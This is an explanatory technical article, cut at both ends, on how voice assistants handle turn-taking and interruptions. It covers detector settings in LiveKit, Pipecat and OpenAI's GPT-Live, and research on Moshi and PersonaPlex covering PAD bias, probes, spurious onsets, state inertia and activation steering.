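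Libraries can change defaults too. OpenAI's own default is `server_vad`, but a forum reply in *How do I handle interruptions with a realtime openai model?* says LiveKit uses `semantic_vad` by default with OpenAI's models. To explain why a particular product interrupted someone, an investigator would need the settings from that session.

### Separating "mhm" from "wait"

A plain VAD doesn't distinguish backchannels from interruptions. OpenAI's `semantic_vad` doesn't either, because its classifier detects whether the user has finished speaking, not whether they want the turn. If interruptions are enabled, a user's "mhm" can stop the assistant while it is reading out the list of trains.

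Pipecat offers a rule that ignores speech below a minimum number of words while the assistant is talking. If the minimum is three, "No, after nine" interrupts the assistant and "mhm" doesn't. But "wait" doesn't interrupt it either, and because Pipecat discards the short transcript, the text model never receives it. The assistant would then ignore a plain request to stop, even if its model would have understood the word.

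LiveKit's filter for this purpose is called *adaptive interruption handling*. After the VAD detects speech, a neural network examines features such as how sharply the sound begins, how long it lasts, and its pitch and rhythm. Natural backchannels are rare in conversations with voice agents because most agents handle them badly, so LiveKit trained the network on hundreds of hours of conversation between people.

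LiveKit's *Solving unwanted interruptions with Adaptive Interruption Handling* reports that the filter rejected 51% of the sounds that would have stopped an agent using VAD alone. Given half a second of overlapping speech, it caught every real interruption in the company's test set. Its precision was 86%, so about one in seven of the sounds it classified as interruptions was something else. It typically needed 216 milliseconds of audio to recognize an interruption. These are the company's own figures, and the announcement doesn't give the number of recordings in the test.

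According to LiveKit's *Adaptive interruption handling*, the filter is less reliable near the start and end of the agent's turn, where it can mistake a real correction for a backchannel. The software therefore uses plain VAD during the first second of a reply. A drawn-out "yeah, okay" would probably stop the agent in that first second but not three seconds later. A one-second timer causes this difference, though someone studying only recordings might think that the language model becomes harder to interrupt as it speaks.

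LiveKit's filter works with cascades but not with speech models such as OpenAI's. Pipecat supports a similar filter, made by the audio company Krisp, that estimates the probability that a sound is a real interruption. Developers can adjust the probability cutoff, which is 0.5 by default, without changing the model that writes the replies.

### Other behaviors that can look like the model's

Several other behaviors that users might attribute to the model can come from the scaffolding.

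| What the user notices | Possible cause | What a developer can change | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The greeting stops after a syllable | The VAD picks up an echo or a click as the microphone opens | Send silence instead of microphone audio until the greeting ends | Pydantic |
| The assistant doesn't answer after the user mutes the microphone | The client stops sending audio, so the VAD never detects the silence that ends the turn | Keep sending silent audio while muted | Pydantic |
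| The assistant speaks up after a long silence | An optional timer requests a reply after 5 to 30 seconds | Change or remove the timer | OpenAI |
| The assistant stops, then resumes about two seconds later | The VAD detected speech, but no words followed | Require a longer sound before stopping | LiveKit |
| The assistant cuts off a long story | An optional limit on the user's words or speaking time | Raise or remove the limit | LiveKit |

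Campbell (2026), in *Configuring turn detection and interruptions in LiveKit Agents*, adds that an agent resuming after a false interruption may replay part of its sentence. The agent can therefore seem to stutter on a noisy phone line.

In some turn-based products, the model helps decide whether to respond. An optional feature of Google's Live API lets the model stay silent if what it hears isn't relevant to it. Pipecat can have the text model begin each response with a marker that indicates whether the user has finished, and the software withholds the reply if they haven't. In both cases, other software still determines when to consult the model. A finding about how Moshi recognizes the end of a turn could be relevant to the model's judgment, but not to the timer that runs first.

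### Why developers build assistants this way

This design lets developers control turn-taking at individual moments in a call. A bank could turn off interruptions while its assistant reads a required legal notice, then turn them back on. OpenAI suggests keeping the VAD but disabling automatic replies when an application needs to check the user's input or look something up before the model replies. This adds some delay but prevents the model from answering before the check is complete.

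Developers can also bypass turn detection with a push-to-talk button. OpenAI notes that this avoids VAD errors and feels fast because the system doesn't wait for silence before responding.

Fixed rules also make behavior easier to predict and debug. If the silence duration is 500 milliseconds, a developer knows that a detected pause of 600 milliseconds will end the turn, whatever the user was talking about. When something goes wrong, LiveKit's session trace shows exactly when the software ended a turn or registered an interruption. Learned detectors are less predictable, since the developer doesn't know in advance how long the software will wait after a given sentence, but the trace still shows which component acted.

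The third advantage is the freedom to change models. LiveKit argues that if the speech recognizer detects the end of a turn, switching to another vendor's recognizer also changes how the agent handles pauses. A separate detector keeps the timing rules the same whichever models a company uses. LiveKit has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells services around its framework, but the argument is sound. A developer can also keep OpenAI's speech model, switch off its turn detection and use LiveKit's detector instead, which is useful for experiments.

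Campbell warns that LiveKit's minimum wait can add to the speech recognizer's own delay, so that an agent takes several seconds to answer a simple "hello." When a speech model's server handles turn detection, most of LiveKit's interruption settings have no effect. A developer may change one of them, hear no difference and wrongly blame the model.

In the standard setup, the server doesn't request output until the user has finished, so a developer would need additional software to produce an "mhm" during the traveler's sentence. GPT-Live, by contrast, ignores these detector settings, according to Pydantic.

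## Full-duplex voice products and the software around them

GPT-Live has no equivalent of the 500-millisecond silence setting. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains how OpenAI took the turn detector out of the audio path. The voice model receives the user's audio continuously and controls the timing itself.

Developers who switch from the Realtime API therefore lose some direct control. According to OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live*, they have to remove any commands that end the user's turn or request a spoken reply. They can still influence the timing through the prompt. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* suggests wordings for a "backchannel policy" that range from none to very frequent, and a sample prompt for a fitness coach asks for eight to twelve small reactions in half a minute. Products that use the same weights could therefore range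 from never saying "mhm" to saying it constantly.

Prompts control turn-taking less precisely than a timer does. OpenAI warns that the model may keep talking briefly after an interruption, even if instructed to stop at once.

### Keeping the audio moving

A turn-based system can tolerate some delay in receiving a recorded turn, but a full-duplex model needs every slice of audio to arrive on time. OpenAI therefore sends audio between the user's device and the voice model on its own fast path and runs searches and other application work separately, so a slow search delays only its own result.

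OpenAI also rewrote its audio-handling software from Python to Go. Uberti and Malkani report that frame delivery is now as smooth at the 95th percentile as it used to be at the median. When packets arrive late, WebRTC can stretch the audio slightly to cover the gap and then speed up playback to catch up. The timing a user hears can therefore differ a little from the timing the model produced.

A long call can also outgrow the model's context window, the amount of material it can process at once. Shortening the history takes time, and the model must then process the shortened version from the start. To avoid an audible pause, OpenAI prepares a second copy of the model with the shorter history while the first keeps talking, and switches to the second when it is ready.

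According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions*, the API version's window holds 128,000 tokens, including audio. When it is more than 90% full, a replacement starts with the original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of history, made up of recent messages and, if available, a summary of older ones.

If those messages contain only text, the replacement lacks information about how the caller sounded or how long they tended to pause. A model that had been waiting through a slow speaker's pauses might start interrupting after the switch. This is speculation, but developers could test it, since the API reports how full the window is. Moshi handles long conversations more simply, by working from about the last four minutes.

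### Handing work to a second model

GPT-Live passes searches and difficult questions to a text model, a process OpenAI calls *delegation*. If the traveler asks for trains to Lyon on Friday, it works roughly like this:

1. GPT-Live generates a special token that requests background work.
2. OpenAI's service sends the conversation so far to a text model. Alternatively, it notifies the developer's own application, which works out the request from the transcript.
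3. The text model looks up the trains while GPT-Live continues to listen and talk.
4. The result comes back as text, and GPT-Live tells the traveler about it in its own words.

In ChatGPT, the text model was GPT-5.5 at launch, and OpenAI said it would keep replacing it with newer ones. Developers using the API can choose GPT-6 Astra or another company's model, according to OpenAI's September announcement, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). To reduce the wait, ChatGPT's server starts the text model when the call begins and has it process the initial context before GPT-Live needs it.

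Delegation can also affect when the assistant speaks. If the developer's application does the background work, OpenAI's service automatically prompts the model for a short spoken acknowledgement, such as "let me check." The developer can delay this prompt, and the application can cancel it by sending an empty update in time. Two assistants with the same model could therefore differ in whether they speak during the wait. OpenAI points out that the model can also say "I'm checking that" without having started a search.

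Interrupting the assistant doesn't stop the background work. When the traveler says "No, after nine," GPT-Live may go quiet while the search for earlier trains continues. According to OpenAI's delegation guide, the application has to track the change and ignore outdated results. If it doesn't, the assistant may suggest the 7:10 train again a few seconds later, and the traveler may think it didn't hear the correction.

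### Turning overlapping speech into messages

ChatGPT still displays a conversation as alternating messages, and parts of its analytics and safety systems also work with separate turns. GPT-Live's audio isn't separated into turns, so a server has to divide it.

According to Uberti and Malkani, the server uses partial transcripts and timing to infer who has the floor, and builds a queue of messages. The newest message is provisional, so its text, timing and even its speaker can change as more speech arrives. Once someone has held the floor long enough, the server makes the message final. ChatGPT can display the provisional version and correct it later, but the analytics logs need the final one.

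A brief "mm hmm" from the assistant while the user is talking doesn't necessarily get its own message. If GPT-Live handled the traveler's call, the record might look like this invented example:

| What happened in the audio | What the messages might show |
|---|---|
| The traveler paused for a second after "a train to Lyon on" | One continuous request |
| The assistant said "mhm" during "Friday" | Nothing |
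| The traveler said "No, after nine" while the assistant was listing trains | The list, followed by the traveler's message |

The model produced the "mhm," but someone reading the messages would think it had stayed silent. The half-second overlap is also missing, unless the timestamps preserve it. The same can happen to a user's backchannel. The server tries to keep the assistant's displayed reply coherent when the user speaks during it, so a reader may not be able to tell which train a "yeah" referred to.

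A study based on these messages would therefore undercount backchannels and overlaps, and it could mistake a change in the server's rules for a change in the model. Moshi's researchers avoid these problems when they work directly with its separate audio streams.

OpenAI's accounts of the API differ on whether developers get turn boundaries. The September announcement says GPT-Live-1 "natively supports turn detection," so developers can keep building around explicit turns. But OpenAI's session guide says that no transcript event marks a completed turn and that the application must group transcript fragments into turns itself. In the guide's example, the assistant says "Sure" while a caller is still speaking, and the guide recommends showing the two captions separately. Either way, turn boundaries would help an application organize the conversation, but the model would still control when it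 speaks.

LiveKit calculates its own turn boundaries for GPT-Live. Its software detects output when the sound rises above the model's background noise, and it treats each continuous stretch as a turn, ignoring pauses shorter than about half a second. An isolated "mhm" could therefore count as a turn, though ChatGPT might omit it. The model doesn't transcribe its laughter, so a text record can leave out a laugh that the user heard.

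### When other software silences the model

LiveKit removes its default VAD when an agent uses GPT-Live, but developers can add one back to stop playback when the user speaks. A cough could then silence the assistant even if the model would have kept talking.

When this happens, the model keeps generating speech and receives no information about where playback ended. LiveKit's own record contains only what played, but the model's API can't truncate the model's context. The model could therefore refer to trains the traveler never heard about. Truncation prevents this error in the Realtime API.

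OpenAI's safety systems can also intervene. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks on both sides of the conversation as it happens. The system can redirect or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message, or end the call. In the API, some interventions cut off the rest of the current speech but leave the session open, so a user could easily mistake this for the model yielding the floor.

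Applications can also add instructions during a call, and OpenAI notes that these can interrupt the model while it is speaking. If a company needs to check every sentence before the user hears it, its application has to hold back the audio, which adds delay.

Some applications need a second speech model. For automated calls that may reach voicemail, OpenAI suggests running a separate Realtime session to detect a recorded greeting or beep. The application can then block GPT-Live's audio until the line is ready for a message. If a person answers, they might hear silence at first because the application is blocking GPT-Live's speech.

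### What the silent test could show

Before ChatGPT users could hear GPT-Live, OpenAI tested it on real calls. It sent a small but growing share of ChatGPT Voice sessions to both GPT-Live and Advanced Voice Mode, but users heard only Advanced Voice Mode.

The test exposed problems that shorter, artificial tests had missed. A supporting component reached its limit earlier than expected, so requests piled up and delays grew. OpenAI had been asking how many requests a graphics processor could handle, but it needed to know how many simultaneous calls the whole system could sustain with every frame on time. Sending a call to a faraway data center also added delay at several points.

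Other faults appeared only during real calls. Long sessions strained memory and storage, and ordinary disconnections revealed timing bugs in the shutdown process. On some dashboards, averages hid individual faulty machines, and some deployed systems had different settings from the tested ones. These findings matter when comparing voice products, because two users of the same model could get different response times due to their location or a faulty server.

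The test couldn't show much about the quality of GPT-Live's conversation, because the users were responding to Advanced Voice Mode. If GPT-Live asked a question, nobody heard it. If it started speaking while Advanced Voice Mode was still waiting, the user would carry on, and the recording would seem to show them talking over GPT-Live.

The beginning of each call is a partial exception, because GPT-Live receives the same audio it would have received in its own conversation until the two systems first behave differently. OpenAI could have used these openings to count how often GPT-Live started a reply during a pause and the user then continued, but Uberti and Malkani don't report such a count. OpenAI relied on separate comparisons by people for evidence on conversation quality.

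### Thinking Machines' interaction model

Like OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab combines a full-duplex model with a slower one. Its *Interaction Models* presents a research preview called TML-Interaction-Small, which processes audio, video and text. Longer reasoning and tool use are handled by a background model that receives the full conversation instead of a single question.

The model alternates between processing 200 milliseconds of input and generating 200 milliseconds of output. These *micro-turns* form a single sequence, whereas Moshi combines parallel streams at each 80-millisecond step. Both designs allow overlapping speech because the model keeps receiving the user's audio while it speaks.

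Thinking Machines trained TML-Interaction-Small's lightweight audio components together with the main network from scratch, whereas Moshi uses the separately trained Mimi. TML-Interaction-Small is also far larger, with 276 billion parameters (12 billion active at a time) compared with Moshi's 7 billion.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that turn-taking belongs inside the model because separate components, such as voice activity detection (VAD), are much less intelligent. For example, VAD can't support a request like "interrupt when I say something wrong" because it doesn't process the meaning of speech. The company also expects turn-taking to improve as models grow. The argument for putting turn-taking inside the model is strong, but the claim about scale needs more evidence because the company's larger models are still too slow for live conversation.

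Even this system needs supporting software to run smoothly. The server must process small pieces of input every 200 milliseconds, and a poor connection makes the experience much worse. Very long sessions remain difficult because audio and video quickly fill the context.

### Connecting Moshi to a text model

Moshi can't look up train times by itself, but researchers have connected it to models that can supply information. *MoshiRAG* (Chien, Orsini and colleagues, 2026) describes a version trained to produce a special token when a reply requires outside information, much as GPT-Live does. The weights are public, and Chien's model card *moshika-rag-pytorch-bf16* lists Moshika, a version of Moshi, as the base model.

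Moshi doesn't transcribe the user, so MoshiRAG adds a separate speech recognizer. After the special token appears, the system waits half a second for the transcript to catch up, then sends the conversation to a text model or a web search. Meanwhile, Moshi gives a general opening such as "Let me check that for you." The developers designed the whole search to take at most two seconds. They had found that existing speech models often took over three seconds after a question to reach the key word of their answer, which left enough time for the search.

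The result enters Moshi gradually. An encoder turns the text into a sequence of vectors, and the system adds one to Moshi's normal input at each frame:

new input at frame i = normal input at frame i + next vector of the retrieved text

A 250-token text would take 250 frames, or 20 seconds, to enter this way. The encoder shortens the sequence by a factor of four, so it takes about five seconds. Moshi can keep listening and speaking throughout.

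Moshi's score on the spoken Web Questions test rose from 26.6% to 68.9% with GPT-4.1 as the outside model. Developers can also change the outside model without retraining Moshi, so a product built this way could quickly become more knowledgeable while its turn-taking weights stayed the same.

Go, Kim and colleagues (2026) worried in *Context Spanning* that MoshiRAG's compression could lose exact details such as times and prices. Their system, built on PersonaPlex, instead inserts the uncompressed text as extra frames, in the same format as PersonaPlex's role prompt. The model processes all these frames at once, between two ordinary frames of conversation.

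Moshi has to insert a result's frames and generate the next ordinary frame within its 80-millisecond step. With 256 inserted frames, this took 62 milliseconds on average, but with 600 it took 86.1. Short results can therefore be inserted without delaying the audio, while a long document could make it late.

With GPT-4.1 as the outside model, Context Spanning answered 67.4% of the GSM8K math word problems correctly, compared with 43.2% for MoshiRAG. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the insertion method, because Go and colleagues also used a different starting model, new training data and a shorter delay before the answer arrived, and they wrote numbers out as words.

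However, their model became worse at waiting. It took the turn in 82.4% of pauses from real conversations, nearly twice the 43.1% that NVIDIA reported for the public PersonaPlex, from which it was trained. Go and colleagues compare it with the earlier PersonaPlex instead, which makes the decline look smaller. The new training data is a likely cause, since it was entirely synthetic and included none of the real telephone calls used to train the public PersonaPlex. Retraining a model to use a search tool can therefore change its turn-taking even in conversations that don't need a search.

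### How closely GPT-Live resembles Moshi

Like Moshi, GPT-Live is full-duplex and outputs text along with its speech. But OpenAI hasn't said whether that text comes before the audio and helps guide it, as in Moshi's Inner Monologue.

| System | Length of a time step | How outside information reaches the voice model |
|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 80 ms | No built-in method |
| MoshiRAG | 80 ms | Compressed text, added gradually to the normal input |
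| Context Spanning | 80 ms | Full text, inserted all at once in extra frames |
| TML-Interaction-Small | 200 ms | Results stream in from the background model |
| GPT-Live | Undisclosed | Text updates; internal method undisclosed |

*One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, says OpenAI did not disclose GPT-Live's parameter count, architectural details, training data or latency. The system card names broad sources of training data, such as the public internet and users, but doesn't explain how the model learned to time its speech. Nothing OpenAI has published shows whether GPT-Live has a token like PAD or keeps the two speakers in parallel streams.

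According to OpenAI's API documentation, an update with outside text reaches GPT-Live over a stretch of the session, and the model may respond before it has used the whole update. That sounds more like MoshiRAG's gradual method than Context Spanning's single insertion, though other designs could behave the same way.

The session guide also describes a feature that isn't in the September announcement. Developers can save a finished conversation and start several new sessions from it, each with the same history, which makes controlled tests easier. A tester could play "I need a train to Lyon on," followed by a one-second pause, to ten copies and count how many reply too early. The API also provides stereo recordings with the user on one channel and the assistant on the other, so the tester can tell who spoke when without relying on ChatGPT's messages.

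## What experiments inside Moshi's network show about interruption and turn timing

Anyone can examine the activations inside Moshi and PersonaPlex, whereas only OpenAI can examine those behind GPT-Live's replies, although an outside tester can count how often it replies too early. Each of PersonaPlex's 32 layers outputs 4,096 activations per frame, according to *DyaPlex* (2026), a system that uses them to generate body movements. Other researchers have searched these activations for signs that a turn is about to end, or changed them during an interruption to see whether the model's answer improves.

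### Two copies of Moshi in conversation

Riera and colleagues connected two copies of Moshi and had them hold 2,880 conversations, each 100 seconds long. One copy played an agent who books medical appointments, and the other played a customer. After a prerecorded prompt introduced the scenario, the copies exchanged audio tokens directly, so echo and network delays can't explain the timing.

The researchers varied three things:

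- *Noise.* The software changed random audio tokens on their way to the other copy. The four levels ranged from none to high. When the probability of a change reached 0.7, the speech became unintelligible.
- *Fine-tuning.* Each copy was either the standard Moshi or a version with extra training on similar topics.
- *PAD bias.* The software subtracted a constant from PAD's score. Each copy had one of three settings.

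A small PAD bias can have a large effect. Moshi converts scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so at a temperature of 1, subtracting b from PAD's score divides its odds by e^b. If PAD has a 99% chance and b is 2 (both numbers are invented), its odds fall from 99:1 to about 13:1, and the chance of some other token rises from 1% to about 7%. If those chances held in every frame, the probability that Moshi starts to speak within a second would rise from about 12% to 59%.

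Researchers can use PAD bias to make Moshi more talkative without retraining it, so the bias is a useful experimental control. However, changing the bias can't show which cues the network uses to set PAD's score.

To compare the two networks, Riera and colleagues used *linear centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which measures how similar two sets of activations are. Let X hold the activations of one copy's final layer, with a row for each frame and a column for each number, and let Y hold the other copy's. After subtracting each column's average,

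CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here Yᵀ is Y with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The numerator is large when numbers in one network rise and fall together with numbers in the other. The denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1. If each network had one number per frame, CKA would equal the square of the correlation between the two numbers, so a correlation of 0.7 would give 0.49. With thousands of numbers per frame, CKA can be high even if the two networks store the same information in different columns.

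The researchers also shifted one recording in time relative to the other. Without noise, similarity peaked at about 0.5 when the shift was near zero and dropped to about 0.25 once the shift exceeded roughly two seconds. In some conversations the peak reached 0.8. Noise lowered the peak, and with heavy noise, similarity at large shifts was below 0.1.

Riera and colleagues compare this similarity with brain-scan studies, in which the activity of a speaker and a listener aligns when communication succeeds. But much of the similarity could arise without coordination, because the two copies have nearly identical weights and each receives both its own speech and the other's. Noise would lower the similarity simply because the copies would then process different sounds. A good control would be a third copy that receives a recording of the conversation but can't influence it. If its activations matched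 a speaker's just as closely, a high CKA wouldn't be evidence that the two speakers adapt to each other.

Similarity also fell as PAD bias increased, and it was higher in pairs that included a fine-tuned copy. These comparisons show what affects similarity, but nobody has changed similarity itself to see what happens to turn-taking, so similarity may have no effect on turn-taking.

### Predicting the end of a turn

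Riera and colleagues also trained probes on two prediction tasks. The first was to predict the end of a stretch of speech, meaning the last frame of voice before at least 80 milliseconds of silence. The second was to predict whether the same copy would then continue (a *hold*) or the other would take over (a *switch*). For the second task, they left out silences longer than a second and overlaps longer than 240 milliseconds.

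Each probe was a small recurrent network, which processes activations in order and retains information from earlier frames. The researchers delayed the probes' input by up to 1.92 seconds, withholding the most recent activations. If the traveler says "on Friday, with a bike," a probe with a half-second delay might have to predict the end of the sentence from activations that came before the word "bike."

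The probes did better than chance on both tasks, hold or switch and end of speech. Noise made them less accurate, while fine-tuning made little difference. As the delay grew, accuracy fell more slowly for hold or switch than for end of speech. PAD bias reduced accuracy in some tests, which makes sense if some turns then started only because the bias had changed PAD's score.

At short delays, the speaking copy's results aren't very surprising, because Moshi generates its next text token from the final layer, and a probe on that layer can almost read off whether that token is another PAD. The listening copy provides better evidence of anticipation because it receives only the other copy's speech, so its activations must contain cues from the words or the voice.

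Accuracy stayed above chance even at the longest delays, but Riera and colleagues consider this estimate optimistic. The conversations were short and all began with the same prompt, so speaker switches probably came at similar times in each. If the agent usually finishes its greeting four seconds in, a recurrent probe can learn to predict a switch at that point by tracking elapsed time. Each probe was trained on only 32 conversations, and the 8 test conversations came from the same scenario.

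The researchers estimated chance performance by training separate probes on shuffled labels. Shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the schedule, so this comparison can't rule out the simpler explanation that the probes track elapsed time. A probe given only the elapsed time would be a better baseline.

Recordings of human conversation avoid some of these problems. In *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models*, Züfle, Polák and colleagues (2026) ran 137 minutes of it through PersonaPlex and a smaller model, F-Actor. They made each model's own streams follow one of the two people, and trained probes to predict, one frame ahead, when that person would give a backchannel such as "mhm." They first silenced the real backchannels so the probes couldn't simply detect them.

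The probes on PersonaPlex identified the right moment more accurately after Züfle and colleagues fine-tuned the model to produce backchannels. Probes can predict human timing from a full-duplex model's activations, but some of their accuracy here came from the fine-tuning. The researchers didn't run this test on Moshi.

The same information can be used to trigger backchannels. A small network reads PersonaPlex's last layer, and when its estimate crosses a threshold, the software inserts a special token where an EPAD would normally go. The model then produces a backchannel. Listeners rated these backchannels 4.37 out of 5 for appropriateness, compared with 4.34 for the original human ones and 3.77 for human ones moved to random places. Developers can change how often the assistant says "mhm" by adjusting the threshold. However, the modified model was worse at waiting. At the normal threshold,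 it took the turn in 63% of pauses from real conversations, up from 44%.

A model can also have the right information and still mistime its turns. *A Harness for Synthesizing Diverse Naturalistic Full-Duplex Conversations* (2026) describes a fine-tuned Moshi that placed speaker changes within one frame of the original when the software fed it the correct conversation up to that point. When the model continued from its own output, its timing drifted from the original. The new timing wasn't necessarily worse, but probe results may not carry over to a model continuing from its own output. Züfle and colleagues' probes, for example, used activations from a model that was following a human recording.

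### What makes Moshi start speaking

The probabilities of Moshi's text tokens show how close it is to speaking. In the invented PAD example, every frame had a small chance of speech, so Moshi would eventually break any silence. *Causal Analysis and Mitigation of Spurious Onsets in Full-Duplex Speech LLMs* (Nishi, 2026) tested whether this happens. Nishi asked for a joke, let the model finish, and then supplied five minutes of digital silence. Moshi started speaking again in 12 of 40 runs, and PersonaPlex in 11 of 40.

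In all 23 cases, the probability of a word jumped from less than one in a billion in one frame to at least 96% in the next. The input never changed, so Nishi attributes the jump to the model's growing record of its own silent output. Excluding unlikely tokens wouldn't prevent such an outburst, because by the time it happens, speech is the likely choice.

Nishi's remedy checks whether the model's speech depends on what the user just said. When the model is about to speak, the software compares its token probabilities with those of a parallel run that received silence in place of the user's latest speech. If the two sets differ by less than a set threshold, the software blocks the speech. In runs that Nishi had not used to set the threshold, the check blocked all 225 unprompted starts by Moshi and all 95 by PersonaPlex, and let through nearly every genuine reply. The comparison usually took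 less than 61 milliseconds, which fits within a frame.

The tests covered only one spoken request and the background noise of one microphone. A live version would also need a voice activity detector, or something similar, to find the speech to mute. If a product used this filter, users couldn't tell whether the assistant was quiet because its model waits before speaking or because the filter was blocking its outbursts.

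Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, studied what raises the probability of speech while the user is talking. They calculated it for each frame as

P(word) = 1 − P(PAD) − P(EPAD)

They played the models 40 monologues about everyday topics, in versions that differed in only one sentence. To remove opportunities to speak, they shortened every pause between words to 0.12 seconds or less, except where they were testing the effect of silence. The table shows how much each version changed the probability of a word, averaged over the two seconds after the sentence.

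| Compared with a neutral sentence | Moshi | PersonaPlex |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question to the model | +0.13 | +0.07 |
| Neutral sentence followed by 1.5 seconds of silence | +0.06 | +0.30 |
| False claim | −0.03 | −0.02 |

Both models reacted to a question and to silence, though PersonaPlex reacted much more strongly to the silence. A false claim made neither model more likely to speak.

In another version, the speaker began by asking the model to interrupt if anything was wrong. Moshi then started speaking after 8% of the false claims and 11% of the neutral sentences. For PersonaPlex, the figures were 10% and 9%. Thinking Machines Lab argued for full-duplex models on the grounds that a VAD can't support a request like this one. Moshi and PersonaPlex didn't follow it reliably either, so a full-duplex design isn't enough on its own to make a model interrupt when asked.

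Since only one sentence differed, Peng and colleagues could measure the effect of what the user said. They don't determine whether the models failed to detect the false claims or detected them and stayed silent. A probe trained to tell true claims from false ones could help answer that question.

### Reading the middle layers

Interruptions pose a different problem because the model has to process the user's words while producing its own. Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, using a method called the *logit lens*.

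A transformer normally converts its activations into token probabilities only at the last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier one. If h is the list of activations at that layer, the probability of token y is

P(y | h) = exp(w_y · h) / Σ exp(w_v · h)

The sum runs over every token v, and w_y and w_v are the final step's weights for tokens y and v. The result is roughly what the model would output if it stopped at that layer. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, cautions that the model may not use the information that the lens finds in an activation.

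Chang and colleagues applied the lens to PersonaPlex while playing it a request to compare renewable energy sources and explain "their pros and cons in daily use." PersonaPlex was silent and its text output was mostly PAD, but its middle layers contained predictions of the user's next word. The most likely tokens included "own" and "pros" after "their," and "cons" after "and." When PersonaPlex answered, the same layers mostly tracked its own words.

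In these selected examples, some of PersonaPlex's layers contain the user's likely next words as text, even though the model, like Moshi, receives only audio tokens from the user. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) makes the same case for speech models that aren't full-duplex. The PersonaPlex finding also fits the idea that Moshi learned to follow the user's sentence because it had to predict the user's audio in training.

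To track the change over time, Chang and colleagues defined two scores for each frame t:

generation affinity = ½ × [P(model's audio token at t | h) + P(model's text token at t | h)]

perception affinity = P(user's audio token at t + 1 | h)

The first score is high when a layer predicts what the model is saying, and the second when it predicts what the user is about to say. For audio, both scores use only the semantic token, which mostly reflects the words. In Moshi and PersonaPlex, the large network outputs text directly and leaves the audio tokens to the Depth Transformer, but the paper doesn't explain how the lens gets audio probabilities from the large network's layers.

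Across 100 questions, PersonaPlex's perception affinity was high while the user spoke and dropped soon after the question ended. Generation affinity rose as the model prepared to answer. In the last few layers, however, it stayed high throughout, because those layers have to prepare the model's next tokens even when the tokens represent silence.

### State inertia

Chang and colleagues then tested interruptions. They asked PersonaPlex a question that called for a long answer, such as how antibiotics work and why resistance is a global concern. Five seconds after the question ended, they played a second question over the reply. For comparison, they played that second question to a model that wasn't speaking.

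PersonaPlex's perception affinity rose almost as soon as the user began speaking if the model had been quiet, but took 7 to 8 frames, or about 0.6 seconds, to rise if it had been talking. Its generation affinity fell after about 5 frames without an interruption, but after about 20 frames, or 1.6 seconds, with one. Chang and colleagues call this delay *state inertia*.

In the invented example of the interrupted list of trains, the traveler starts to say "No, after nine" in frame 3 and reaches "nine" in frame 9. With a delay of 7 or 8 frames, PersonaPlex would have returned to its listening state in about frame 10, when the traveler had already said most of the phrase.

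A layer with low perception affinity might still contain the user's first words in a form that the lens can't decode, because perception affinity only measures how well the lens predicts the user's next sound from that layer. This is one reason the study of interleaved speech models also used probes. Generation affinity has another weakness as a measure of inertia. It measures how well a layer predicts the model's own output, so it is bound to stay fairly high while the model is still talking. A slow decline may partly reflect a model that is slow to stop.

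The way Moshi combines its inputs may contribute to the problem. Its large network adds the tokens from both speakers into a single vector at each step. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares this general approach, which it calls channel fusion, with keeping the user's audio in a separate memory, using two otherwise similar models. The model with channel fusion answered questions better, but when it failed to stop for an interruption, the user's words were more likely to make its own sentence incoherent. Lu and colleagues didn't measure state inertia, so it's unclear whether a separate memory would shorten the delay.

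### Testing the first word

If state inertia makes a model miss the start of an interruption, the model should do worst when the first word matters most. Chang and colleagues built the *Zero-Buffer Benchmark* to test this. Each question starts with its subject, as in "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?" A model that misses "submarine" is left with only "flies in the clouds, right?" and might well say yes.

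The benchmark has 50 subjects, each with one true and one false description, for 100 questions. The model gets every question twice, once while it is quiet and once while it is giving a long answer to something else. A speech recognizer transcribes the replies, and GPT-4.1-mini scores them on two measures. *Correctness* is the share of questions answered correctly. The *initial word occurrence rate* is the share of replies that name the subject or a direct synonym.

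The second score can underestimate how much the model understood. A reply of "No, they don't" gets no credit for the first word, even if the model understood the question. The absolute values are therefore hard to interpret, but the comparison between quiet and interrupted models is still useful.

Correctness is the weaker measure because half of the statements are true. A model that agreed with everything could get about half right, depending on how strictly the judge treated short answers. Without an interruption, Moshi scored 43% and PersonaPlex 49%, so neither score shows that the model was good at judging the statements.

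### Steering the model back to listening

A correlation between slow activations and missed words could have many causes, so Chang and colleagues tried changing the activations through *activation steering*, which adds a chosen vector to a layer while the model runs. In *SteerablePlex*, Zheng, Züfle and colleagues (2026) use "steering" to mean written instructions. Rather than edit PersonaPlex's activations, they trained it to follow instructions that another model inserts into its text stream during a conversation.

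Chang and colleagues built their vector from the earlier conversations, which contained none of the benchmark questions:

1. They averaged the two affinity scores over layers 12 to 24 for each frame.
2. They labeled a frame "listening" if its perception affinity was above a threshold and its generation affinity below another, and "speaking" if the reverse was true.
3. They averaged the activations of each group and subtracted one average from the other:

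perception vector = average of listening frames − average of speaking frames

When the user interrupts, the software adds this vector to the activations h at layer 23:

new h = h + 5.5 × (1 − k/3) × perception vector

Here k is 0 in the first frame of the interruption, 1 in the second and 2 in the third, so the multiplier falls from 5.5 to 3.7 and then 1.8. The steering ends after 240 milliseconds. These are the settings for Moshi and PersonaPlex. For Raon-SpeechChat, a full-duplex model from the Korean company Krafton, the researchers used layer 26 and a starting strength of 1.2.

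| Model | Measure | No interruption | Interruption | Interruption with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | First word named | 67% | 29% | 64% |
| Moshi | Correct answer | 43% | 22% | 34% |
| PersonaPlex | First word named | 74% | 40% | 72% |
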